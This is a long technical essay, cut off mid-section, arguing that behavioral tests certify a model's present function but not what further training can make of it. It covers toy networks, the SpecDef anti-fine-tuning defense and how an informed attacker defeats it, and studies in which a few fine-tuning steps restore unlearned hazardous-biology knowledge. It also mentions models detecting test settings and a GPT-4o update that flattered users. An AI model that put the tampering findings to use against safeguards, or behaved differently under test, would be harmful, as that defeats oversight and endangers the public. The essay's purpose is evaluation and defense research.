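# Why behavioral evaluation certifies a function but not a modifiable model

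## What behavioral evaluation measures and what can change afterwards

Behavioral evaluation tests an AI model by its outputs. An evaluator gives the model inputs (exam questions, requests for dangerous help, a long task in a simulated office) and judges the answers, while the numbers inside the model stay fixed. Companies test their models this way before release, and governments increasingly build such tests into their rules for AI. The results hold for the model as tested, but many models change afterwards. Developers update them, customers train them further on their own data, and anyone with the hardware can alter a model once its developer has published it for download.

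Two models can give the same output on every input, so that no test of outputs can tell them apart, and still become very different after the same further training. A clean result therefore supports a claim about what the model does now, but not about what someone could easily turn it into.

### Weights and the functions they compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The letter θ stands for the whole list of weights, which in large models contains hundreds of billions of numbers.

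With its parameters θ fixed, the network computes a fixed function f_θ from inputs to outputs. In a language model, the input is a text, and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers even though the function has not changed.

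Many different lists of weights compute the same function. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = a · max(0, w · x)

The rule max(0, z), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With w = 2 and a = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. With w = 6 and a = 1 it also gives 6, and the two networks agree on every other input as well. In general, multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) formally defines two networks as functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Rescaling depends on the shape of ReLU and fails for smoother rules such as the sigmoid. Reordering works for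 any rule, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives the next layer the same sum. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

A reparameterization changes a network's weights but leaves its function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in modern networks to symmetries of this kind, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) also includes transformations of attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. The choice among equivalent weights makes no difference to a user, but it can affect further training, because training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest, and the gradient depends on the weights' current values. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues,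 who move a network's weights without changing its error in order to change the gradient.

### How a finished model changes, and who changes it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, and others use it to adapt the assistant to their own work. A common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction means training 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service because it makes training faster and more affordable. Continued training works the same way on a larger scale, with enough new text to add a language, a field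 of knowledge or a year of recent events.

Quantization and pruning make a model smaller. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the model needs about a quarter of the memory it would need at 16 bits. Pruning sets weights to zero where they seem to contribute little. People who compress a model this way usually want its behavior to stay the same, but changing the weights also changes the function. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists quantization, pruning and merging several models into one among the changes known to impair a model's safety.

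The developer can make any of these changes, and Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning after release as a normal way to keep a large model current without repeating its expensive first training. Such updates can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could do because it held the only copy of the model.

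Customers change models through fine-tuning services, in which they supply the data and a company runs the training. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as their example of a closed model that customers can fine-tune. But according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and no customer will be able to create a new fine-tuning job from January 6, 2027. Services built on open-weight models have meanwhile grown. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one on which customers train models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters with their own data and training code.

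Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. The developer of an open-weight model puts its weights up for download, and copies remain even if hosting sites later take the model down. Input and output filters catch many harmful requests in a company's own product, but they are trivial to disable for someone running the model on their own hardware. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that organizations also routinely fine-tune models on their internal documents, and earlier studies found that even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can undo safeguards.

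### Untested inputs and changed weights

A good test result falls short of a guarantee for two separate reasons, which discussions of AI evaluation often run together.

One limit of behavioral evaluation is the coverage gap between the inputs an evaluator tried and all possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different strings of just 20 tokens, far more than anyone could test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behavior found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the model's worst behavior. An untried prompt may produce something worse. A less obvious source of the gap is that models can distinguish test settings from real use, which Bengio and colleagues report they do increasingly often. Good behavior on prompts that look like tests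 is therefore weak evidence about behavior on prompts that look like ordinary use.

The modification gap lies between the function a model computes and what its weights become when someone changes them. Testing every possible input would close the coverage gap, because the evaluator would have a complete table of f_θ, but it would not narrow the modification gap. Every set of weights that computes f_θ produces the same table, so the evaluator cannot tell from it which set the developer has, and the outcome of the next hundred training steps depends on that.

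Che and colleagues mention the coverage gap and the modification gap together, as reasons why searching for bad prompts covers the possible attacks poorly, but the two gaps need different remedies. Evaluators can narrow the coverage gap with more prompts, cleverer prompts and more realistic test settings. To address the modification gap, an evaluator has to change the weights and test again, or find an argument about the weights.

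### Harm within a budget

Let H(f) be the greatest harm that a function f does on any input, by whatever measure of harm the evaluator has chosen. Then define:

R(θ, B) = the greatest value of H(f_θ′) over all weights θ′ that someone can reach from θ by allowed changes costing at most B

B is the modification budget. With a budget of zero nobody changes anything, and R(θ, 0) is just H(f_θ), the worst that the present model does. A bigger budget only adds options, so R never falls as B grows. That gives a chain of inequalities:

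worst behavior found in testing ≤ R(θ, 0) ≤ R(θ, B)

The coverage gap is the left-hand inequality and the modification gap is the right-hand one. Behavioral evaluation estimates R(θ, 0) from below. If a model already gives dangerous help, it can do so at every modification budget, because leaving the model alone is always an option. But a good result does not carry over to larger budgets, because two functionally equivalent models θ₁ and θ₂ have equal R(θ₁, 0) and R(θ₂, 0), while R(θ₁, B) and R(θ₂, B) may be far apart.

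Any real claim that uses this definition has to list the allowed changes, since a safeguard may survive fine-tuning on one kind of data and break under another kind, or under rounding. It also has to give the budget a unit. Casper and colleagues note that researchers count tampering in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and these can give quite different impressions. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues tested their models against up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text, but the training took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows how much the need to find suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

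With an unlimited budget, the starting point doesn't matter, because anyone with the resources to train a model from scratch can overwrite θ. Casper and colleagues point out that, in practice, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. It therefore makes no sense to require that R stay low at every budget. It is more useful to ask how fast R rises with budget, and whether it is still low at the budgets the relevant people have.

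Nobody expects a car's crash test to cover what a mechanic later does to the car. Leaving later changes out of testing seems reasonable when they are rare, expensive or the buyer's own responsibility, but much less so when they are cheap and a normal part of use, as fine-tuning and quantization are for open-weight models. Che and colleagues appeal to the engineering rule that a safety-critical system should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use; engineers design buildings to bear several times their intended load. For a published model, the expected stresses include changes to the weights, which developers have often left out of their testing. Che and colleagues observe that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering.

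How much the modification gap matters depends on who can reach the weights. If a company keeps a model to itself and never changes it, the modification budget is zero and only R(θ, 0) matters. The gap opens when the company updates the model, and the company can close it by repeating its tests on the new weights before users get them. The gap also opens if the weights leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A fine-tuning service is an intermediate case, because the provider can limit what customers train on and can test the results. For an open-weight model, the gap exists from the first download, and the developer's later tests don't cover the versions that other people make.

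### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for harm

To quantify R, researchers need a measure of harm that they can safely compute thousands of times. For hazardous biology, many use WMDP-Bio. To measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) had academics and consultants write multiple-choice questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The full benchmark also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part has 1,273 questions in the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes.

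Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The evaluator usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. With 1,273 questions, chance alone typically moves a pure guesser's score by a bit over one percentage point in either direction, so a difference between 25% and 27% is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge. Che and colleagues measured 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, before any attempt to remove its knowledge.

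Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and tested two models on them before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Each time, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge of the same factual kind. The questions do not measure laboratory skill or the ability to carry out a long plan, and Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to put the facts together.

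Middling scores also need careful interpretation, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, gets 46% right. They therefore also report results on a subset of 868 questions that excludes those three other language models could answer from the options alone, and on a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

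A low score describes f_θ at a budget of zero, but whether the model lacks knowledge is a question about θ. Li and colleagues infer the second from the first when they write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Their own unlearning method brought two models' scores down to nearly the level of guessing, yet they acknowledge that it does not prevent open models from relearning the hazardous information.

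## Networks with identical outputs that respond differently to training

Even in a network with a single hidden unit, which is small enough to train by hand, two sets of weights can compute the same function but respond differently to the same training example. Sometimes the weights differ only in scale, and changing the learning rate compensates for the difference. In other cases, one network has a useful part that doesn't yet affect its outputs, and the other lacks that part.

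### Rescaled weights

The earlier network f(x) = a · ReLU(w · x) returns x for every positive input and 0 for every other input, both with (a, w) = (1, 1) and with (a, w) = (10, 0.1), so we can't distinguish the two versions by testing their outputs.

Now train each of them on one example, in which the input 1 should give 2. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(f(1) − 2)². Gradient descent moves each weight against the derivative of the loss, by an amount equal to that derivative times the learning rate, here 0.1. The derivatives are:

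∂L/∂a = (f(1) − 2) · w

∂L/∂w = (f(1) − 2) · a

Both networks start with f(1) = 1, so the bracket is −1 for both. The step adds 0.1 · w to a, and 0.1 · a to w.

| Starting weights (a, w) | Output at x = 1 | Weights after one step | New output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.011 |

The first network moves toward the target. The second shoots far past it, and its loss rises from 0.5 to about 40.6, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight. The large a increases the small w by 1, ten times w's original value, and then multiplies the new w by about ten.

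Writing r for the gap 2 − f(1) and η for the learning rate, the output after one step is:

(a + ηrw)(w + ηra) = aw + ηr(a² + w²) + η²r²aw

The first and last terms on the right depend only on the product aw, which is 1 in both networks. The middle term is the first-order change, and it scales with a² + w², which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. Among pairs with aw = 1, the balanced pair (1, 1) has the smallest sum, and the sum has no upper bound.

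After the first step, the second network's output is 9.011 too high, and the second step corrects for this by lowering w to about −7.9. The unit then outputs 0 for every positive input and both derivatives are 0, so further training on this example changes nothing. Under the same training, the first network settles at 2.

A smaller learning rate avoids this problem. At a rate of 0.002, one step takes the second network from 1 to 1.20002, almost exactly the value the first network reached at 0.1. But at 0.002, the first network only reaches 1.004. So neither network is inherently easier to train, and anyone who can choose the rate can bring either one to the target.

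This remedy is harder to apply in a large network, because many units with different imbalances usually share one learning rate. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each on four standard datasets. They started from both balanced weights and a functionally equivalent copy in which they had rescaled randomly chosen units, typically by a factor of about ten. Gradient descent did considerably worse from the unbalanced copy, and in many cases the errors were too large to fit on their plots.

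Attention heads in language models can be rescaled in a similar way. A head compares tokens using two weight matrices, the query and the key matrix, and only their product affects the output. Multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c therefore leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports 66 tests of this kind on the attention layers of trained text classifiers. No prediction changed, but the first-order change that a plain gradient step makes to the product grew by a factor of 10 to 23. This range was calculated for a single step, not a full training run.

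The same paper also tested how this difference affects pruning. Some pruning methods rank attention heads by the size of their gradients and remove the lowest. One such method removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, but the two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model then classified 94.84% of the test sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance. This was the largest gap in 14 tests, and it came from deliberate rescaling. The eight public models that the paper examined were much less imbalanced, and balancing them took rescaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Mild rescaling still produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on one task, though the gap on the sentiment task stayed below one point.

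### A detector with no connection to the output

The second example compares the same one-unit network with (a, w) = (0, 1) and with (0, 0). The input x is 1 when some feature is present, such as a particular word, and 0 otherwise. In the first network, the hidden unit detects the feature, but its outgoing weight a is 0, so the detection does not affect the output. In the second, the incoming weight w is also 0. Both networks output 0 on every input.

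Both networks now train on the same example as before, with a target of 2 at x = 1, so the gap is now 2. In the first network, the first step adds 0.1 · 2 · 1 = 0.2 to a, and the output at x = 1 rises from 0 to 0.2. The output passes 1 on the seventh step and continues toward 2. In the second network, the update of a is proportional to w, and the update of w is proportional to a. Both are 0, so neither ever changes, whatever the learning rate.

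The second network is stuck only because its weights are exactly zero, and a small positive value is enough to let it learn. With w = 0.001 instead of 0, its output rises, but takes more than forty steps to get halfway to the target. The gap between the two networks is wider when the feature is complicated. Suppose the unit has 1,000 inputs and the feature is a particular weighted combination of them. The first network already has the combination and only needs to learn one number, the outgoing weight, while the second also has to learn the combination from data.

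LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a correction to its weights, computed as the product of two thin matrices. This product should start at zero so that training begins from the original model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that if both matrices started at zero, their gradients would stay at zero and the correction would never change. The usual practice is therefore to set one matrix to zero and fill the other with random numbers. The model's initial outputs are the same whichever matrix is filled, but the paper finds that the two versions train in fundamentally different ways when the model is wide.

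An experiment on game-playing agents is closer to the case of a network with a long training history. Such agents can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) froze the last layers of a partly trained network and introduced two identical, randomly initialized copies of those layers, adding the output of one and subtracting the output of the other. The two outputs cancelled, so the agent's predictions did not change. Training then changed only the added copy and the network's earlier layers. In the Atari game Phoenix, where the original agent had stopped improving, the modified agent ended with about twice the original's score. In Robotank, where the original was still learning well, the modification made no difference.

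*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports little benefit from this method, called *plasticity injection*, on a different set of tasks, at any of three points in training. The method also changes the network's structure, so the two agents differ in more than the values of their weights. But the Phoenix result shows that an agent's current predictions do not always determine how much it can still learn.

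### SpecDef, a rescaling for language models

If rescaling can spoil training in a toy network, a developer might use it deliberately to publish a model that runs normally but resists fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, called SpecDef (spectral deformation), and explains why it slows training and where it fails.

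A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretch factors for a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest, σ₁, is the most it can stretch any input. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number α, such as 10,000. Next to each changed layer, it adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, as a and w do in the first example, so the model's outputs stay the same. The added layer has no activation function such as ReLU, so the method also works in models whose activation functions do not allow simple rescaling. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, treating ten layers takes under 15 seconds.

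The theory behind SpecDef connects singular values to curvature, and curvature to the number of training steps. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots. In the one-unit network, once the output matches the target, the largest curvature of the loss equals a² + w², which differed between the two networks above.

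For a large network, the curvatures form a matrix H of second derivatives, with one block for every pair of layers. Some of these blocks are products of three matrices, A · B · C, in which B is the weight matrix of another layer. In a network with three layers, for instance, the block for the first and third layers has the weights of the second in the middle. Rosati and colleagues prove that in such a case:

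σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the outer matrices, which depend on the data and the other layers. The two cosines measure how closely the directions that B stretches most align with those of A and C. As long as neither cosine is zero, raising σ₁(B) proportionally raises the minimum possible curvature of the whole network. If either is zero, the inequality gives no useful lower bound. SpecDef therefore enlarges several singular values in several layers to make a good alignment more likely.

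Classical optimization theory links curvature to training time. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature, so that L is at least σ₁(H), and let D be the distance from the starting weights to a solution. Plain gradient descent works best at a learning rate of 1/L, and (L · D / ε)² steps are enough to bring the gradient below a small number ε. Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients on bowl-shaped losses, brings the loss within ε of its minimum in √(2L · D² / ε) − 1 steps. If D stays the same, multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the first step count by 100 million and the second by about 100.

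These formulas are worst-case guarantees, so they do not prove that every training run on a given model will be slow. SpecDef also relies on a practical limit. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about one in a million, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. If the curvature is so high that training diverges at every larger rate, no usable rate is left.

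Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, after an unlearning method had lowered its WMDP-Bio score to about 20%. They trained the model on hazardous biology questions three times at each of five learning rates. Without SpecDef, the score passed 60% after 26 to 120 steps on average. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run broke down within about 10 to 20 steps, meaning that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Average scores stayed between 19% and 22%. They count a breakdown as a successful defense because the attacker ends up with a damaged model. None of ten earlier defenses held up across learning rates in the same test.

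Before anyone trained the treated models, their scores on four general benchmarks had changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at one billion. These changes come from rounding error, and in exact arithmetic the scores would not change at all.

How large α must be depends on the task. Setting α = 10,000 did not stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning to answer harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, some runs broke down, but the average score still passed the 60% target after about 13 steps, compared with 293 for the original model. It took α = 1,000,000 to make every run fail. On gpt-oss-20b, α = 1,000 also made training faster at the lowest rate, with an average of 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one run broke down. The toy network behaves the same way, since a larger a² + w² speeds up learning until the steps become too long. A developer who chose a moderate α without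 testing it could therefore publish a model that is easier to misuse than the original.

The protection is weak at any α against an attacker who knows the method. Rosati and colleagues prove that the attacker can reduce the largest singular value from M to its k-th root by making the model k times larger. Tripling the model's size, for example, reduces a value of a million to a hundred. The model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of α, and the defender gains little from choosing a larger α. In an experiment on a small model with 360 million weights, with every layer treated, restoring fast training took about 4 times as many weights at α = 100,000 and about 10 times as many at α = 10 million. At that highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which an ordinary gaming computer can handle.

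A second theorem extends this limit to other methods. Under fairly standard assumptions about the data and the network, any method that can raise curvature without bound while preserving the model's function has to work through the weight matrices, and the same counterattack applies. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can help where nobody is trying to defeat them, for instance by making it harder for a customer to remove safeguards by accident. The methods do not stop a capable attacker. SpecDef also blocks both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, which removes much of the reason to publish weights.

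### Whether the difference belongs to the model

A serious objection to drawing conclusions about models from examples like (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is that the two pairs may be the same model written in different units, like a distance given in miles and in kilometers. Ordinary gradient descent depends on the choice of units, so the differences in training would then be a fault of the optimizer.

Some optimizers are unaffected by rescaling. Path-SGD, which Neyshabur and colleagues propose, divides each weight's gradient by a number computed from the other weights on the same paths through the network. In the one-unit example, it divides the derivative for a by w², and the derivative for w by a². One step at rate 0.1 then takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). Both networks now output 1.21, and they remain rescaled copies of each other. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that this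 holds in general, and in their experiments the training curves from balanced and unbalanced weights were identical. The method adds little computing time. Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla (2015), in *Symmetry-Invariant Optimization in Deep Networks*, give two other update rules that have the same aim and need little computation. *G-SGD* (2018) notes that two older methods, Newton's method and natural gradient descent, are also unaffected by rescaling.

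Every form of gradient descent uses a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between two sets of weights. Usually the metric treats all weights alike, and people forget it is there. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that converting the metric along with the weights makes gradient descent follow the same path in any coordinates, in the limit of very small steps. On this view, (10, 0.1) trains differently because someone converted the weights without converting the metric.

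The objection is correct that someone who knows two models differ only by rescaling can remove the difference with almost no effort. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, consider the first example as a possible lock on fine-tuning and reject it because anyone who inspects the weights can see the imbalance. Bad scaling therefore does not protect a model from a determined attacker.

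But a published model is a file of numbers with no record of their units. Anyone who downloads (10, 0.1) and runs a standard training program will apply the standard metric to those numbers. Kristiadi and colleagues study changes of coordinates for the whole weight space. They distinguish these from moves between two points in one space that happen to give the same output, which they leave to future work. Two weight files in the same format that give the same output are two such points.

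Rescaling also affects the most common optimizers. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, divide each gradient by its recent size, so on the first step every weight moves by about the learning rate. With Adam at rate 0.1, (1, 1) again goes to (1.1, 1.1) and an output of 1.21, while (10, 0.1) goes to (10.1, 0.2) and an output of 2.02. The outputs still differ, though much less than under plain gradient descent, where the second was 11.011. *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports that AdamW's update depends on the scaling even after the optimizer's stored history is correctly converted. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers that estimate curvature or otherwise adjust for the geometry of the weights. The most successful, Muon, could still train the protected model at α = 1,000, but every run broke down at α = 100,000. Path-SGD's guarantee would not help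 here, since it covers the rescaling of single units and SpecDef stretches directions that mix many units.

Whether the two networks in the first example differ in a way that matters for safety therefore depends on who changes them and how. If R(θ, B) allows only AdamW at ordinary learning rates, a model with SpecDef and the same model without it have very different values of R. If it allows everything that an informed attacker could do, the two differ by the extra computation that a larger model requires. Sakamoto and colleagues account for this by defining adaptation cost as the fewest hours of processor time in which an attacker could reach a given performance on a given task, using any procedure they could actually carry out. The total includes the search for a good learning rate. Both findings can be true of the same model. The finding about AdamW is useful to a company worried about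 careless customers, but only the finding about informed attackers applies to theft or deliberate misuse.

The objection doesn't apply to the second example either. Rescaling multiplies w by a positive number c and divides a by it, which turns (0, 1) into (0, c). This is never (0, 0), so no choice of units turns one network into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes similar pairs of ReLU networks that compute the same function although neither rescaling nor reordering connects them. The survey also describes *functional dimension*, a measure introduced by Grigsby and colleagues that captures the difference. It is the number of independent ways in which small changes to a network's weights can change its function. It is 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where small changes can only make the output steeper or flatter. For the second pair, it is 1 at (0, 1), where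 changing a lets the detector affect the output, and 0 at (0, 0).

A better optimizer does not remove this difference. Methods that correct for scale multiply or divide the gradient, so a gradient of zero stays zero. Theories that factor out scale tend to exclude points like (0, 0). *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all rescaled copies of a network as a single object and defines curvature for that object. The definition requires every rescaling other than c = 1 to change the weights, so it does not apply at (0, 0), where no rescaling changes them.

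An informed attacker could still nudge the second network off zero, which would soon be enough if the network had only one input. With 1,000 inputs, the attacker would also need data to learn the feature, whereas the owner of the first network already has the detector and only has to connect it. An evaluator who sees both networks output 0 on every input cannot tell which task an attacker would face.

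## Unlearned models that regain hazardous knowledge after a few training steps

A language model that scores 25% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights with no working connection to the output. In February 2025, Che and colleagues measured how much a little training and several other attacks could raise the scores of 65 unlearned models.

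### Sixty-five models under eleven attacks

All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to it and saved eight versions at even intervals during each run, then added one model released by another team. Each method trained the model to forget 1,600 short excerpts from hazardous biology papers while preserving how it handled up to 1,600 excerpts from Wikipedia.

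Gradient difference trains the model to predict the hazardous text badly and the ordinary text well. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disturbs the model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) when the input is hazardous. Representation rerouting turns those activations perpendicular to their original direction. ELM trains the model to imitate a model that doesn't know the subject.

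Five of the eleven attacks used only prompts. Three were automated searches for text that raises the score, one had a language model write and revise the text, and one was a short introduction written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations while it ran, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work on any question, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer.

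A method can easily bring the WMDP-Bio score down by ruining the model, so Che and colleagues also computed an unlearning score that penalizes this:

S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy of random guessing. U and U′ measure general usefulness before and after, with a quarter of the weight on each of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval, and half on MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers. An unchanged model scores 0, and a model that drops to guessing on WMDP-Bio without losing general usefulness scores 1. Representation rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general usefulness from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

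The table gives the best version from each method.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio accuracy | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
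| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting would have looked nearly perfect to an evaluator who used only prompts, because the best of five prompt attacks recovered two points. Tampering recovered 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed. Prompt tests also misranked the methods' resistance to tampering. RepNoise had a lower hazardous-knowledge score than RMU under prompts (0.30 against 0.34) but a higher one under tampering (0.65 against 0.57). Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, kept the score low, and its models could barely write fluent text, with an MT-Bench score of 0.12 against 0.78 for the original.

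Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples could raise the model's hazardous-knowledge score by more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. Their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the highest scores in their table may have come from those longer runs. The smallest run, a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, still raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

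The fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for prompts. Che and colleagues put it at 1 to 16 forward and backward passes through the model, while the two gradient-based prompt searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes.

### What tampering shows about an unmodified model

These results matter for open-weight models, but Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help evaluate a model that nobody will modify. Because of the coverage gap, evaluators may miss a prompt that brings out hazardous knowledge. If a few training steps bring it out, they at least know that the model may contain hazardous knowledge that a better prompt could elicit.

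To check this, they treated their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks an evaluator has not thought of. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score at least as much as the best prompt attack did. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that the researchers who had built the unlearned models could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

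Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. A single run shows only that R(θ, B) is at least as high as the score it reached, and a prompt can score higher, as the institute's attack did on five models. On the original Llama model, the best prompt attack also scored higher than the best tampering attack, 0.75 to 0.71. Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from eight training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent tests.

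Milder tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, was a better predictor of which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks. Its success correlated with the success of those attacks, including the institute's. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst outcome under prompting, allowing tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average outcome. Results on WMDP-Bio were also poor predictors of results on a different biology test from the UK institute, so tampering can help predict the success of new attacks on the same task without revealing much about other tasks.

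*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites earlier work in which handwritten prompts extracted hazardous information from an RMU model that had held up well against many automated prompts. Still, the 0.66 for representation rerouting does not measure the present risk for a company that keeps its weights private. The best prompt found so far reached 0.28, and possibly no prompt will ever do much better.

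### Hidden and removed knowledge

One objection is that the fine-tuning taught the models the material again. A model trained on biology papers could do better on biology questions whether or not it knew the answers before.

The single-step result is hard to explain this way. The 64 excerpts had at most 512 tokens each, so at most about 33,000 in total, and came from papers chosen as harmless. One update on so little text can hardly have taught the model the answers to a quarter of a 1,273-question test.

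However, the objection has some merit when training is longer. Rosati and colleagues retested nine unlearning methods, partly with the models that Che and colleagues had released. At the attacker's best settings, the average run scored above 60% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions after 20 to 66 steps. But the same training also raised the score of a Llama 3.1 model without unlearning from 48% to over 60%. Some of the gain in the unlearned models must therefore have come from practice with the question format or from new learning.

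Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates recovery from teaching. They begin with a definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and call the answer Y. An unlearning process U has removed the answer from the weights θ if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the other answer been true. In symbols:

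I(U(θ), Y) = 0

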